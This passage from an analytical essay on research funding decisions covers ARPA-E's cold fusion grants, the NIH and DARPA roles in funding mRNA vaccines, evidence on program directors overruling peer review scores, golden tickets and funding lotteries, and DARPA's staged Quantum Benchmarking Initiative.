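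ARPA-E awarded the grants because it agreed that cold fusion was worth investigating, and it endorsed nothing beyond that. Some cold fusion researchers saw the grants as a vindication, according to Popular Science's *Cold fusion is making a scientific comeback*. The agency does not seem to have published an overall conclusion since.

The clearest positive result of recent years came from Curtis Berlinguette, who had led part of Google's search and continued the work at the University of British Columbia. In August 2025 his group reported in *Nature* that it had fired deuterium ions at one side of a palladium target while an electrochemical cell loaded more deuterium into the other. Switching on the cell raised the fusion rate, measured by counting neutrons, by about 15%.

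The measured fusion came from accelerated ions striking the metal, a process physicists have understood for decades, and the cell only made it somewhat more frequent. Fleischmann and Pons had claimed something different. The apparatus used about 15 watts and produced roughly a billionth of a watt from fusion, and the group did not claim any excess heat.

### When a rejected claim deserves another test

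DARPA's hafnium contracts cost less than either Google's or ARPA-E's search for cold fusion, so the price alone does not explain why hafnium became an embarrassment. DARPA paid for production planning, which could be useful only if the trigger was real. Google and ARPA-E paid for experiments that would be useful even if cold fusion was not real, because a clear failure would give other funders a reason to stay away.

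The weight of a negative result also depends on how likely the test was to detect a real effect. Suppose a funder thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true. If a test would detect a real effect 95% of the time, a negative result lowers that chance to about 0.05%. If it would do so only 30% of the time, because nobody can reliably create the right conditions, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 0.7%. The Argonne experiments were close to the first case, because Collins had described what to do and their X-rays were far stronger than his. Many tests of cold fusion have been closer to the second.

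Supporters of cold fusion are still not entitled to unlimited new tests, because a claim can never be ruled out if its supporters add a new condition after every failure. A funder can reasonably ask them to name the conditions in advance and to say what result would make them give up. The organizers at Brookhaven asked only the critics to commit in advance in this way, and refused the controls that would have made a positive result believable.

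The two claims also differed in their potential benefit. By Collins's own numbers, the hafnium trigger used more energy than it released, so a positive result would have been important for physics but would not have made a weapon practical. After the second failure at Argonne, a defense agency had little reason to pay for more tests. Cold fusion would be extremely valuable if it worked, so even a very small chance of success can justify an occasional search costing a few million dollars, as long as the search improves on the last one, such as by using more sensitive detectors or a new way of loading the metal. A funder can estimate the value of such a search before paying for it.

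Evelyn Wang, ARPA-E's director, set a harder goal in ARPA-E's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces $10mm in Funding to Projects Studying LENR*. She asked whether the area shows promise or whether it was possible to "conclusively show that it does not." No set of experiments can rule out cold fusion for every metal, temperature and method of preparation. ARPA-E could more realistically ask supporters which experiment they trust most and have someone else run it.

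## Messenger RNA, refused by review panels and backed by DARPA

Known physics gave strong reasons to doubt the hafnium bomb and cold fusion. The doubts about messenger RNA vaccines were mostly practical, and researchers eventually overcame them. Reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned down early proposals for the work, and DARPA later paid two companies to pursue it. This is often told as a story about timid reviewers and a bold agency, which leaves out that the NIH also paid for the crucial experiment and that DARPA made its decision years later, with much more evidence.

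### Using cells as vaccine factories

To make a protein, a cell copies the relevant gene from its DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), a short-lived molecule that carries the instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Cells also make proteins from mRNA produced in a laboratory. In a vaccine, the mRNA encodes a piece of a virus, such as the spike on the coronavirus, and the immune system learns to recognize that piece without exposure to the virus.

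mRNA is attractive for vaccines because it is quick to make. A laboratory can make it from a chosen gene in a few hours, while older methods involve growing virus in vats of cells for months, according to *Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, a history from the think tank Institute for Progress. In 1988, Robert Malone of the Salk Institute proposed using mRNA as a drug.

mRNA therapies faced two main obstacles. First, cells have sensors that react to foreign RNA, which is normally a sign of infection. According to the review *mRNA-based therapies*, laboratory-made mRNA set off these sensors, and many of the cells died before making much protein. Second, the mRNA had to reach the inside of the cell intact, but common enzymes destroy it quickly. Lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat that protect the mRNA and help it enter the cell, eventually solved this second problem. Pieter Cullis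 and colleagues in Vancouver pioneered these particles, largely with Canadian government money.

### Who paid for the 2005 experiment

Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, has said the university demoted her in 1995, after she failed to win grants for her mRNA research. She later teamed up with Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted a vaccine against HIV. IFP reports that the NIH and other funders rejected their proposals.

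The pair wanted to know why some RNA provokes the immune system more than other RNA. RNA from mammals contains many chemically altered building blocks, and bacterial RNA has far fewer. Karikó (2005) describes how she, Weissman and two colleagues tested whether the alterations made the difference:

1. They made RNA in the laboratory and replaced one or two of its four building blocks with natural variants, for example pseudouridine in place of uridine.
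2. They mixed the RNA with a fatty substance that helps it enter cells, and left it on human immune cells for an hour.
3. Over the next several hours they measured the inflammatory signals that the cells released.

The altered RNA caused a much weaker reaction or none. In 2008 the researchers showed that pseudouridine also makes mRNA last longer and yield more protein.

Leading journals had rejected the 2005 paper as an "incremental improvement". That looks foolish now, but the paper gave little indication of its importance. Its closing summary mentions autoimmune disease and viral RNA before the design of "therapeutic RNAs". Over the next several years, Karikó and Weissman received only two invitations to speak about it. Luigi Warren, whose work at Harvard led to the founding of Moderna, nearly gave up on the same problem before someone at a nearby laboratory pointed him to their solution.

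The paper acknowledges three grants, all from the NIH. The grant numbers show that two came from its infectious disease institute and one from its dental institute. The paper does not list the grants' holders or purposes. The grants may have covered research on HIV or immunity in general, in which case no panel had endorsed mRNA as a treatment. Even so, it is wrong to say that the NIH refused to pay for the discovery. It also gave small-business funding to RNARx, the company Karikó and Weissman started. RNARx closed in 2009 after failing to agree with the university on a license to the two scientists' patents.

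The NIH gave little support in the early years, though. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) traced the grants cited in papers by the scientists behind 121 relevant patents and by other key researchers. They counted one directly relevant grant between 1985 and 2001, compared with 21 in 2019 alone. Annual funding rose from under $1 million to more than $10 million. Because the method starts from successful inventions, it cannot show how many applicants the NIH turned away.

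Experts had some reason to be skeptical. DNA vaccines had disappointed, and in 2007 Merck abandoned an HIV vaccine that used a virus to carry genes into cells, after a trial found no benefit and hints of harm. In 2005, the dean of Duke University's medical school had refused to keep funding Eli Gilboa, who had treated tumors in mice with mRNA in 1996. IFP argues that mRNA vaccines could have arrived much sooner, but still considers the pessimism reasonable given what people knew.

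### Why DARPA went ahead

Dan Wattendorf, an Air Force doctor and geneticist, led the DARPA program that paid for mRNA research. DARPA's *Adept/P3* dates the agency's first investment in mRNA vaccines to 2011. Most of the industry experts Wattendorf consulted were skeptical because of their experience with earlier gene-based vaccines. He credited his ability to go ahead anyway to DARPA's habit of giving managers broad freedom.

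Wattendorf argued that troops may have to leave at short notice for a place with a dangerous disease, but a vaccine can take weeks or months to protect them. Injecting ready-made antibodies works faster, but manufacturers grew these in hamster cells, which was expensive and took about a year to set up. He proposed giving people the genetic instructions for an antibody so that their own bodies would make it. He hoped to go from finding an antibody to delivering it in 90 to 120 days.

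He told Splinter's *DARPA thinks it has a solution to Ebola* that the main barriers were institutional, because experts on antibodies, vaccines and Ebola rarely worked together. Alan Schmaljohn, a virologist at the University of Maryland, replied that the idea had occurred to many scientists long before. They had not pursued it, he said, because:

- the body might not make enough of the antibody
- viruses mutate and could escape it
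- doctors would have no way to switch production off

Wattendorf's answer to the first objection relied on electric pulses that help DNA enter cells, which did not solve the delivery problem for mRNA. He answered the second by aiming for only a few months of protection. He had a good answer to the last, at least for RNA, which breaks down by itself. DARPA was funding DNA and RNA side by side, so it had not chosen mRNA over DNA.

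### The awards to CureVac and Moderna

The first large mRNA award went to a group led by CureVac, a German company. CureVac (2011) announced on November 15 that DARPA had selected its four-year, $33.1 million project with the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur and a French nanoparticle company. DARPA covered only part of the cost. CureVac had finished early human trials of mRNA vaccines against prostate and lung cancer before DARPA selected the project.

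Sanofi could license the vaccines only if the project met agreed criteria. In July 2014, CureVac's chief executive said the technology had reached "all significant milestones" (Outsourced Pharma, 2014), which is encouraging, although he was describing his own company's product.

DARPA started smaller with Moderna, giving it a $0.7 million seedling grant in March 2013. On October 2, it followed with a grant of up to $24.6 million over as long as five years (Moderna, 2013). The grant was for antibodies, but a letter about Moderna's patents, published by Law360, says the company also used DARPA money on vaccines against the mosquito-borne viruses Zika and chikungunya.

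DARPA's *ADEPT* describes how the antibody work advanced. From 2013 to 2016, researchers showed that the method protected animals from chikungunya. Over the next two years, Moderna tested it in primates and learned to manufacture it to medical standards. The company then paid for a trial in 22 healthy volunteers and reported in 2019 that the method was safe and produced protective levels of antibody.

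DARPA calls this the "first-ever human clinical trial with an RNA vaccine", but the volunteers received mRNA for an antibody, not a vaccine. CureVac had already begun testing an mRNA rabies vaccine in people in 2013, and Moderna followed with a flu vaccine in 2015. By 2020, small trials had shown that people could tolerate mRNA and make useful proteins from it, but no large trial had shown that an mRNA vaccine prevented disease.

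### How much credit DARPA deserves

DARPA provided about a fifth of the $337 million in pre-pandemic US government funding that Lalani and colleagues could trace. The largest share came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's office for emergency drugs and vaccines. Private money was at least as important. The drug company AstraZeneca had paid Moderna $240 million up front in March 2013, months before DARPA's main award, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moderna lands $25M grant to develop its RNA platform against infectious diseases*. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* reports that BioNTech, the German company that later worked with Pfizer, raised $270 million in 2018.

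| Source of money before 2020 | Amount | Recipient or purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $148 million | Moderna's Zika vaccine | Lalani and colleagues |
| NIH | $116 million | Basic research and some trials | Lalani and colleagues |
| DARPA | $72 million | CureVac and Moderna | Lalani and colleagues |
| AstraZeneca | $240 million | Moderna | Fierce Biotech |
| BioNTech's investors in 2018 | $270 million | BioNTech | *Nurturing Deep Tech* |
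| Gates Foundation | $75 million | Moderna and BioNTech | IFP |

The three government figures are in 2022 dollars. The list leaves out Canadian and German public money and most private investment.

BioNTech is the best evidence that the vaccines did not depend on DARPA. DARPA did not fund the company, yet the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was the first to receive emergency authorization in the United States, in December 2020. That vaccine and Moderna's both used modified building blocks of the kind Karikó and Weissman had studied, and relied on research led by Barney Graham, much of it at the NIH, into the shape of the spike protein. Once the pandemic began, the US government spent about $2.2 billion on clinical trials and $29.2 billion on doses.

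DARPA probably had more influence on Moderna's direction. In 2013 the company said it would focus first on rare diseases and cancer, but it turned toward vaccines that same year. Making vaccines available even slightly earlier can save many lives. IFP cites an estimate that starting vaccinations five weeks earlier could have saved about 14,000 lives in American nursing homes, or 400 a day. If DARPA's $72 million brought the whole campaign forward by one week, it cost about $26,000 for each life saved in nursing homes alone. But nobody has shown that it saved a week, and credit for any time saved would be hard to divide.

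### Two different decisions

In the 1990s, NIH reviewers were judging a fragile molecule that inflamed cells and had no good means of delivery. By 2011, DARPA could see that modified mRNA avoided much of the immune reaction, that cancer patients had received mRNA in trials, and that companies were prepared to develop it. A drug company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a vaccine only to see the outbreak end, but the Pentagon would value the preparedness a vaccine platform offered even if no outbreak came.

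The comparison therefore can't show that program managers choose better than peer reviewers. A fairer one would require knowing how DARPA would have judged Karikó's proposals in 1995, which nobody can know. DARPA's choices also didn't clearly distinguish the best version of the technology. CureVac stayed with unmodified mRNA and withdrew its Covid vaccine after it was only about 48% effective in a large trial in 2021, although new variants and a low dose may have contributed to that result.

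IFP argues that money was the main constraint all along, because governments solved many of the remaining problems within months once they started spending in 2020. That seems too strong. The spending came after years of work on lipid nanoparticles, and the pandemic sped up vaccine trials because so many volunteers were catching the disease. More money in the 1990s would probably have helped, but less than the speed of progress in 2020 suggests.

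The refusals are hardest to defend where a small experiment could have settled an objection. The 2005 study used cells in laboratory dishes and needed no patients or factory. A panel worried about inflammation could have rejected a large mRNA program and still funded a small study of what caused the inflammation.

### The cancellations of 2025

On August 5, 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that BARDA would end 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. Some were existing contracts and others were proposals BARDA had not yet funded, including ones from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. A few contracts in their final stages could continue, and the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA in the department. HHS had already revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine in May, according to The Cancer Letter's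 *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu", but his department cited no study in its announcement. He wanted the money to go to safer vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutated, and the department mentioned vaccines made from whole viruses.

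Kennedy was partly right about infection, because protection against mild Covid fades within months. But the vaccines do much more to prevent severe illness and death. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid vaccines prevented 1.1 million American deaths in their first year, and about 92% of fully vaccinated Americans had received an mRNA vaccine. Mutation is a problem for whole-virus vaccines too. Manufacturers make most ordinary flu shots from killed virus and still must update them regularly for new strains.

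Madad called the decision a dangerous reversal that put millions of lives at risk in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*. Coller (2026) argued in *Defending Against the Next Bioweapon* that mRNA is the only countermeasure fast enough to keep up with newly designed biological weapons. "Only" is too strong, since antibodies and other vaccines may help, but speed was also Wattendorf's reason for funding mRNA.

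Kennedy, like Wattendorf, overrode the prevailing view among experts. If Wattendorf had been wrong, DARPA would have lost some tens of millions of dollars, and other funders could still have continued. Kennedy applied one judgment to 22 projects, so if he is wrong about mRNA, the country loses whatever they would have produced. Private companies can replace some of the money for seasonal vaccines, which they can sell every year, but they have little reason to develop vaccines for a pandemic that may never happen.

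Evidence on flu has gone against him. Five weeks before the cancellation, Moderna reported that its mRNA flu vaccine prevented about 27% more illness than a standard shot in a trial of some 40,000 adults aged 50 and over. An advisory panel to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously supported the vaccine, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. Lupkin (2026) reported in *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* on August 1 that the agency was about to decide whether to approve it. Approval could make it the first mRNA flu vaccine on the market.

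## How ARPA-E chose when its reviewers disagreed

ARPA-E allows a fairer comparison of program managers and peer reviewers than the mRNA story, which can't show which of them chooses better. The energy agency asks outside experts to score every full proposal, then lets its program directors recommend the ones they prefer, so its records show which proposals would have been funded on scores alone. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used those records in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, which they call the first quantitative study of individual discretion in research funding.

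The researchers had some ties to the subject. Their analysis began as a consulting job for the National Academies, which were assessing ARPA-E, and Kearney is an investor with a venture firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E has funded.

### What the scores would have funded

Each ARPA-E program starts from a technical target. For the program called BEEST, it was electric-car batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. Applicants first send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages about one in five to write a full proposal, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Usually two to four experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants may reply to the criticism. The program director recommends which proposals to fund,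 and the agency's director nearly always agrees.

Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. For each program, they ranked the proposals by score and set a hypothetical cutoff that would have selected as many proposals as the program funded. BEEST funded 9 of 74 proposals, so its cutoff was the ninth-highest score.

The proposals were ranked in three ways, which can give different winners. For example, if three reviewers give one proposal 4, 4 and 4, and another 5, 5 and 1, the first has the higher average but the second has the higher top score. The last column of the table covers the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015.

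| Ranking by | Scores of 4, 4, 4 | Scores of 5, 5, 1 | Winner | Funded projects below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 4 | 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 52% |
| Mean score | 4 | 3.7 | 4, 4, 4 | 55% |
| Highest score | 4 | 5 | 5, 5, 1 | 47% |

More than half of the finished projects would have lost to other proposals if ARPA-E had chosen by mean score. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) reports that NIH officials depart from the order of the scores only about 5% of the time.

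ARPA-E's directors paid some attention to the scores. If they had ignored them, about 69% of the projects they chose would have come from below the cutoff, because they rejected about that share of proposals. Directors also seem to have differed a great deal. In an earlier version of the analysis, the National Academies found that the share of low-scoring choices ranged from about 30% in one program to 91% in another.

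### Champions and detractors

Goldstein and Kearney then used regression to estimate how the chance of selection changed with one feature of a proposal while the others stayed the same, comparing proposals only within the same program. Each extra point of mean score raised the chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. If ARPA-E had funded the proposals with the highest mean scores, the increase would have been about 47 percentage points.

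Among proposals with the same mean score, those with more widely spread scores were also more likely to win. By these estimates, the proposal scored 5, 5, 1 has a clearly better chance than the one scored 4, 4, 4, because its lower mean reduces its chance of winning by about 8 percentage points but its wider spread adds about 32.

This finding is fragile, because the spread of two scores is weak evidence of how much experts in general would disagree. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped the proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant.

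A related finding held up better. In a regression that included both the highest and lowest scores, a high top score raised the chance of selection and a low bottom score made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that detractors did not deter directors, who favored proposals with at least one champion (a reviewer who rates a proposal highly when others do not).

A proposal scored 5, 5, 1 has two enthusiasts and one critic, while a proposal scored 5, 2, 2 has a lone champion. One of the regressions helps to separate these cases because it includes the median, or middle score, which is 5 for the first proposal and 2 for the second. In that regression, an extra point on the median counted about three times as much toward selection as an extra point on the highest score. The estimates imply that 5, 5, 1 easily beats 4, 4, 4, while 5, 2, 2 does about as well as 3, 3, 3. The highest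 score counted for more when Goldstein and Kearney looked only at proposals with three or more reviews, so a lone champion may have had some advantage. Still, the evidence that directors overruled lone critics is stronger than the evidence that they followed lone champions.

Some directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments. The two therefore tested whether any of fifteen words in the reviews, including "risky", "novel" and "unrealistic", predicted selection. After controlling for the mean score, only "creative" did. It appeared in just 2% of reviews, and with fifteen words tested, there is roughly a 14% chance that at least one would look this strong by luck.

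Program directors may have chosen low-scoring proposals for reasons other than boldness. They wanted each program to try several technical approaches, so they might pass over a good proposal that resembled a better one. They sometimes knew that a reviewer was working outside his field or always scored harshly. They also read the applicants' replies to the reviews, which aren't in the data.

### How the low-scoring projects turned out

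Of the 165 finished projects, 45% had led to a publication, 42% to a patent application and 32% to some market engagement, such as private investment or a new company. A quarter had led to none of these, and 8% to all three.

Projects with low mean scores did about as well as the others. They were about 3 percentage points more likely to have a patent application and 6 points less likely to have a publication, and both differences could easily be due to chance. But 165 projects are too few to show that the groups were equal. The 95% interval for the difference in patent applications runs from about 20 points lower to 25 points higher.

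Two of the fifteen main comparisons went against the directors. Projects that at least one reviewer had scored very low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to produce any of the three results. One or two results like this are to be expected by chance in fifteen comparisons, but these two are still a reason to read a detractor's comments carefully before dismissing them.

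The measures are also poor guides to what ARPA-E wants. The oldest projects had started only six years before the data ended, and a new energy technology can take decades to spread. A count of patents, like a hit rate, gives no extra weight to an enormous success.

Nobody knows what became of the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down, which is the most serious gap in the evidence. Funding a low scorer meant giving up one of these proposals, so they are the right comparison. Suppose 40% of low-scoring projects and 40% of the other funded projects lead to patents. The directors improved on the scores if 30% of the rejected high scorers would have led to patents, but did harm if 50% would have, and the published results would be the same in both cases.

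Evidence from hiring suggests some caution about overruling scores. The National Academies cite a study of companies that gave job applicants a test but let managers overrule it. Applicants whom managers hired despite low scores left their jobs sooner than those who had scored higher.

### How much review scores predict

Overruling reviewers' scores discards useful information only if the scores predict how projects turn out. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Li and Agha, who studied nearly thirty years of the NIH's main research grants. According to the National Academies' summary, among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents, even after adjustment for the researchers' records and institutions.

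Other researchers found that scores predicted much less. According to Goldstein and Kearney, Fang and colleagues reanalyzed the same grants and found that scores predicted output only near the very top. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart and lung institute. Given one grant that led to a highly cited paper and one that did not, choosing by score would have identified the first about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

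These results are compatible because a small average difference can show up clearly across thousands of grants and still be almost useless for choosing between two of them. Nearly all such studies also include only funded grants, so they don't show how the rejected proposals would have performed. The scores may be more useful for rejecting hopeless proposals than for ranking good ones.

Chance matters a great deal for proposals near the funding line. When Graves and colleagues simulated assigning different reviewers to Australian applications, 59% of the 620 winning proposals sometimes lost. Svege's *Why do reviewers disagree?* (September 2026) covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from some reviewers habitually differing from others, about 24% came from the application, and more than half was unexplained. A funder therefore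 can't fix the problem by replacing harsh reviewers.

### Whether disagreement marks a new idea

The argument for backing disputed proposals assumes that reviewers mark down unusual ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this with an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They had 142 researchers each score 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who wrote them. They measured novelty by how many pairs of keywords in a proposal had never appeared together in the medical literature.

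A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel proposals scored clearly lower. Reviewers were also harder on proposals close to their own specialty. They scored the closest proposals about one point out of ten lower than the most distant ones. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws.

The result on reviewers' expertise is more reliable than the one on novelty, because proposals were randomly assigned to reviewers, whereas novelty can't be randomly assigned. The penalty for novelty was small and could be distinguished from chance only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as topic and the authors' publications. They also could not rule out that very novel proposals were worse on average.

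In the experiment, reviewers also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so looking for disagreement may be a poor way to find new ideas. If all the reviewers mark an original idea down, it has no champion. A study of 49 journals, which Wang cites, likewise found that reviewers disagreed about equally regardless of how novel the paper was. In a separate experiment with 605 reviewers, however, scores varied more for riskier proposals, which suggests that disagreement may be a better sign of risk than of originality.

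Many scientists would still risk funding a project that reviewers disagree about. Carson and colleagues gave biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants sets of four real project summaries with invented review scores, and asked which they would fund first. The researchers were willing to choose a project with a slightly lower mean score if its reviewers disagreed more, especially in their own fields. They cut disputed projects first when the budget shrank, but did not add many when it grew. Carson and colleagues estimate that following the preferences of the scientists closest to each field would change about 10% of funding decisions when money is tight.

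That is far less discretion than ARPA-E's directors used, and it shows only what scientists prefer when the money is hypothetical. Some of the caution in peer review comes from averaging scores, not necessarily from timid reviewers. An average hides the difference between a project that everyone finds acceptable and one that some find brilliant.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used one since 2017 in its Villum Experiment program. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three panel members independently rate each anonymous proposal, and every reviewer has one "decisive vote". The foundation tries to fund every proposal that gets one.

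A 2026 White House science report recommended golden tickets, according to COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities*. The National Science Foundation's budget request for fiscal 2027 proposes trials of them. The same request would cut the foundation's funding by 54% (Zhang, 2026), so any golden tickets would have to be funded from a much smaller budget.

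Tickets could rescue many rejected proposals. In one Swiss competition, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line. No funder has published outcomes that would show whether such proposals were worth rescuing.

Wang looked for an answer in a large computer-science conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Wang asked which of 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 would have been the best choices if the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year. The table shows the difference, in percentile points, between the later citations of those choices and those of papers chosen at random.

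| Rule for choosing the extra papers | Difference from a lottery |
|---|---|
| Highest mean score | +6.6 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 |
| Widest disagreement | +1.9 (could be luck) |
| One unusually strong supporter | −1.1 (could be luck) |

Wang measured unusually strong support as the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its mean score. Picking papers by this measure did about as well as a lottery and worse than taking the next-ranked papers. Picking by the highest single score seems to work only because papers with one high score tend to have a high mean, and its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the mean.

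This is the best test so far of the theory behind golden tickets, and its results are discouraging. But the papers described finished research, which is easier to judge than a plan, and about three in ten had no citation record that Wang could find. Average citations are also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, which are the main reason for having tickets. And a reviewer with only one ticket a year might use it more carefully than they would assign a score, perhaps drawing on knowledge that isn't reflected in the score.

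Evidence from NIH grants offers some support for Wang's alternative of going further down the list. In 2009, a US stimulus law let the NIH's heart and lung institute fund 165 grants that had missed the usual funding cutoff. Their citations per dollar were not clearly different from those of 458 grants that had met it.

Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that reviewers who must decide whether to use their tickets before the panel meets may waste them on proposals that would have won anyway, while those who decide afterwards may be discouraged by the objections they heard. Tickets can also let personal preferences influence funding. Feliciani suggests that reviewers explain in writing why they expect the panel to reject the proposal and why it should be funded anyway. So few proposals win this way that a funder may need many years to tell whether tickets help.

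A bad ticket at least wastes only one grant, which would not be true of a champion rule for warnings.

### Drawing lots

Some funders have concluded that reviewers shouldn't claim to distinguish between proposals near the funding line when they can't. The Swiss National Science Foundation has let panels draw lots among such proposals since 2022. Its statistical model estimates a range for each proposal's rank, and a proposal can enter the draw if its range crosses the funding line.

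According to DORA, a group that promotes reform in research assessment, New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery to award its exploratory grants. Reviewers judge only whether the research could be transformative and whether it is exploratory but viable. Any proposal that gets a yes on both from most reviewers enters the draw. This suits a high-risk funder well because an odd but plausible proposal can win funding without being any reviewer's favorite.

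The British Academy draws lots among all applications that pass a quality check. After it adopted the lottery, applications rose by about 70%, and the share from people of Asian descent rose from 13% to 19%, according to a Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026). A German foundation holds its lottery first, to decide who may write a full proposal. After that change, the share of grants going to women rose from 38% to about 47%, and the estimated cost of review fell by about 68%. Both are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may have contributed.

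They also describe who applied and who won, but it will take years to learn whether the research was any better. Critics object that a lottery ignores how a project fits with existing methods and open questions, which experts can judge, and that taxpayers may dislike seeing their money handed out by luck. A lottery makes most sense for choosing among proposals that experts have already failed to tell apart, because using it earlier discards what the experts know.

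### Peer review as a guard against favoritism

Reviewers can do more than predict which projects will succeed. Goldstein and Kearney note that defenders of peer review value its resistance to corruption and political influence. An official who alone awards millions of dollars can reward friends or come under pressure from a politician. DARPA's hafnium manager had previously supported colleagues of the physicist whose claim he went on to fund, and no panel of outside reviewers had the power to stop him.

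Panels have favorites too, and critics have long complained of "old boy" networks among reviewers. But a researcher with one friend on a panel still has to persuade the other reviewers. A golden ticket, which lets one reviewer approve a proposal alone, weakens this protection. A program director's discretion weakens it further, because a director decides on a whole program.

ARPA-E has some safeguards. A director with a conflict of interest must hand the proposal to a colleague, the head of the agency approves every choice, and directors normally leave after about three years. But the agency finds new directors mainly by word of mouth, which may keep people from the same circles in charge.

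The outside scores are a further safeguard even when directors overrule them, because an auditor can compare the directors' choices with the scores. Without that record, repeatedly passing over high scorers in favor of former colleagues would look like expert judgment.

The NIH has proposed replacing exact scores with broad categories, which would weaken this kind of record. One category, "Competitive", would cover everything from the 26th to the 50th percentile. In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) objects that officials might then make their own undocumented rankings from the written comments, and that their decisions would become less consistent. Marcum wants the NIH to publish the scores of all applications, including those it rejects. Researchers could then trace what became of high-scoring proposals that were rejected, which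 the ARPA-E study did not do.

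## DARPA's test of quantum computing claims

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) examines the same companies for years and ends by testing their hardware, whereas ARPA-E's reviewers score a proposal on paper. QBI began in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033, which is DARPA's term for one that is worth more than it costs.

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. A quantum computer manipulates many qubits together so that wrong answers tend to cancel out, which could make some calculations, for example in chemistry, much faster. But qubits are fragile, and if one operation in a thousand goes wrong, a calculation with a million operations has almost no chance of finishing correctly.

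Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into a single, more reliable "logical" qubit. Google demonstrated this in December 2024 on a chip where each step up in size roughly halved the error rate, according to *Microsoft's Majorana Qubit* by the consultant Marin Ivezic (2026). At that pace, cutting errors from one in a thousand operations to one in a billion would take about 20 steps, each adding more qubits than the last.

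Outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that it will build a useful quantum computer. A demonstration with a hundred good qubits does not show that the company can make and connect a vast number of them, and companies keep most of the evidence about manufacturing as trade secrets. The common task method, which let DARPA compare speech recognition systems, works only when competitors can already attempt the task. Even a quantum computer that works perfectly may not be worth buying. In *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a call for new entrants, DARPA says that nobody has rigorously compared most proposed uses with the best ordinary computing.

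### Three stages

DARPA first tried the approach in a pilot program called US2QC, for which the agency asked to hear from anyone who thought they could build a useful quantum computer in less than ten years. Joe Altepeter, who ran the program, said the goal was to "reduce the danger of strategic surprise", according to The Quantum Insider's *DARPA Collaborating With Atom Computing, Microsoft and PsiQuantum* (2023). The 2033 deadline matches that ten-year limit, counted from 2023.

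The pilot began with those three companies. DARPA then moved Microsoft and PsiQuantum into a second phase, in which each had to design a smaller prototype and defend the design before a government team (DARPA, 2023). QBI extended the method to the rest of the industry.

| Stage | What DARPA examines | Expected length | Most it will pay one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the design for a complete machine is plausible | 6 months | $1 million |
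| B | Whether the research plan could produce the machine | About 12 months | $15 million |
| C | Whether the machine can be built as designed and will work | About 36 months | $300 million |

Under the 2026 call, a company sends a short abstract and, if DARPA invites it, presents for one hour and answers questions for two. In Stage A, the company has about three months to write a draft design, which it defends at a review in the fourth month. The government team later presents its understanding of the design to the company. This sensible step exposes misunderstandings and makes it harder for a company to rely on vague descriptions. DARPA pays up to $150,000 at the start, up to $500,000 for the review and up to $350,000 for the final report.

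In Stage B, the company lists the main risks in its plan, explains how it will reduce them, and names the prototypes that would show that it has succeeded. These prototypes are exams in Heilmeier's sense. The company and the government team also prepare the experiments for Stage C, in which the government team tests components and large prototypes directly.

DARPA's payments in Stage C may not exceed half of what the company spends each year on developing the machine. To collect the full $300 million over three years, a company would have to spend about $200 million a year. The rule ensures that someone other than DARPA also risks money on the claim. But it favors companies with rich backers, and a high-risk funder is supposed to help original ideas that no investor will fund.

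### Who does the testing

DARPA leads the test team, which consists of government employees and outside experts under contract. It asks national laboratories and similar federal research centers to contact the test team rather than enter their own designs. It has put out a separate call for people who can build better testing tools.

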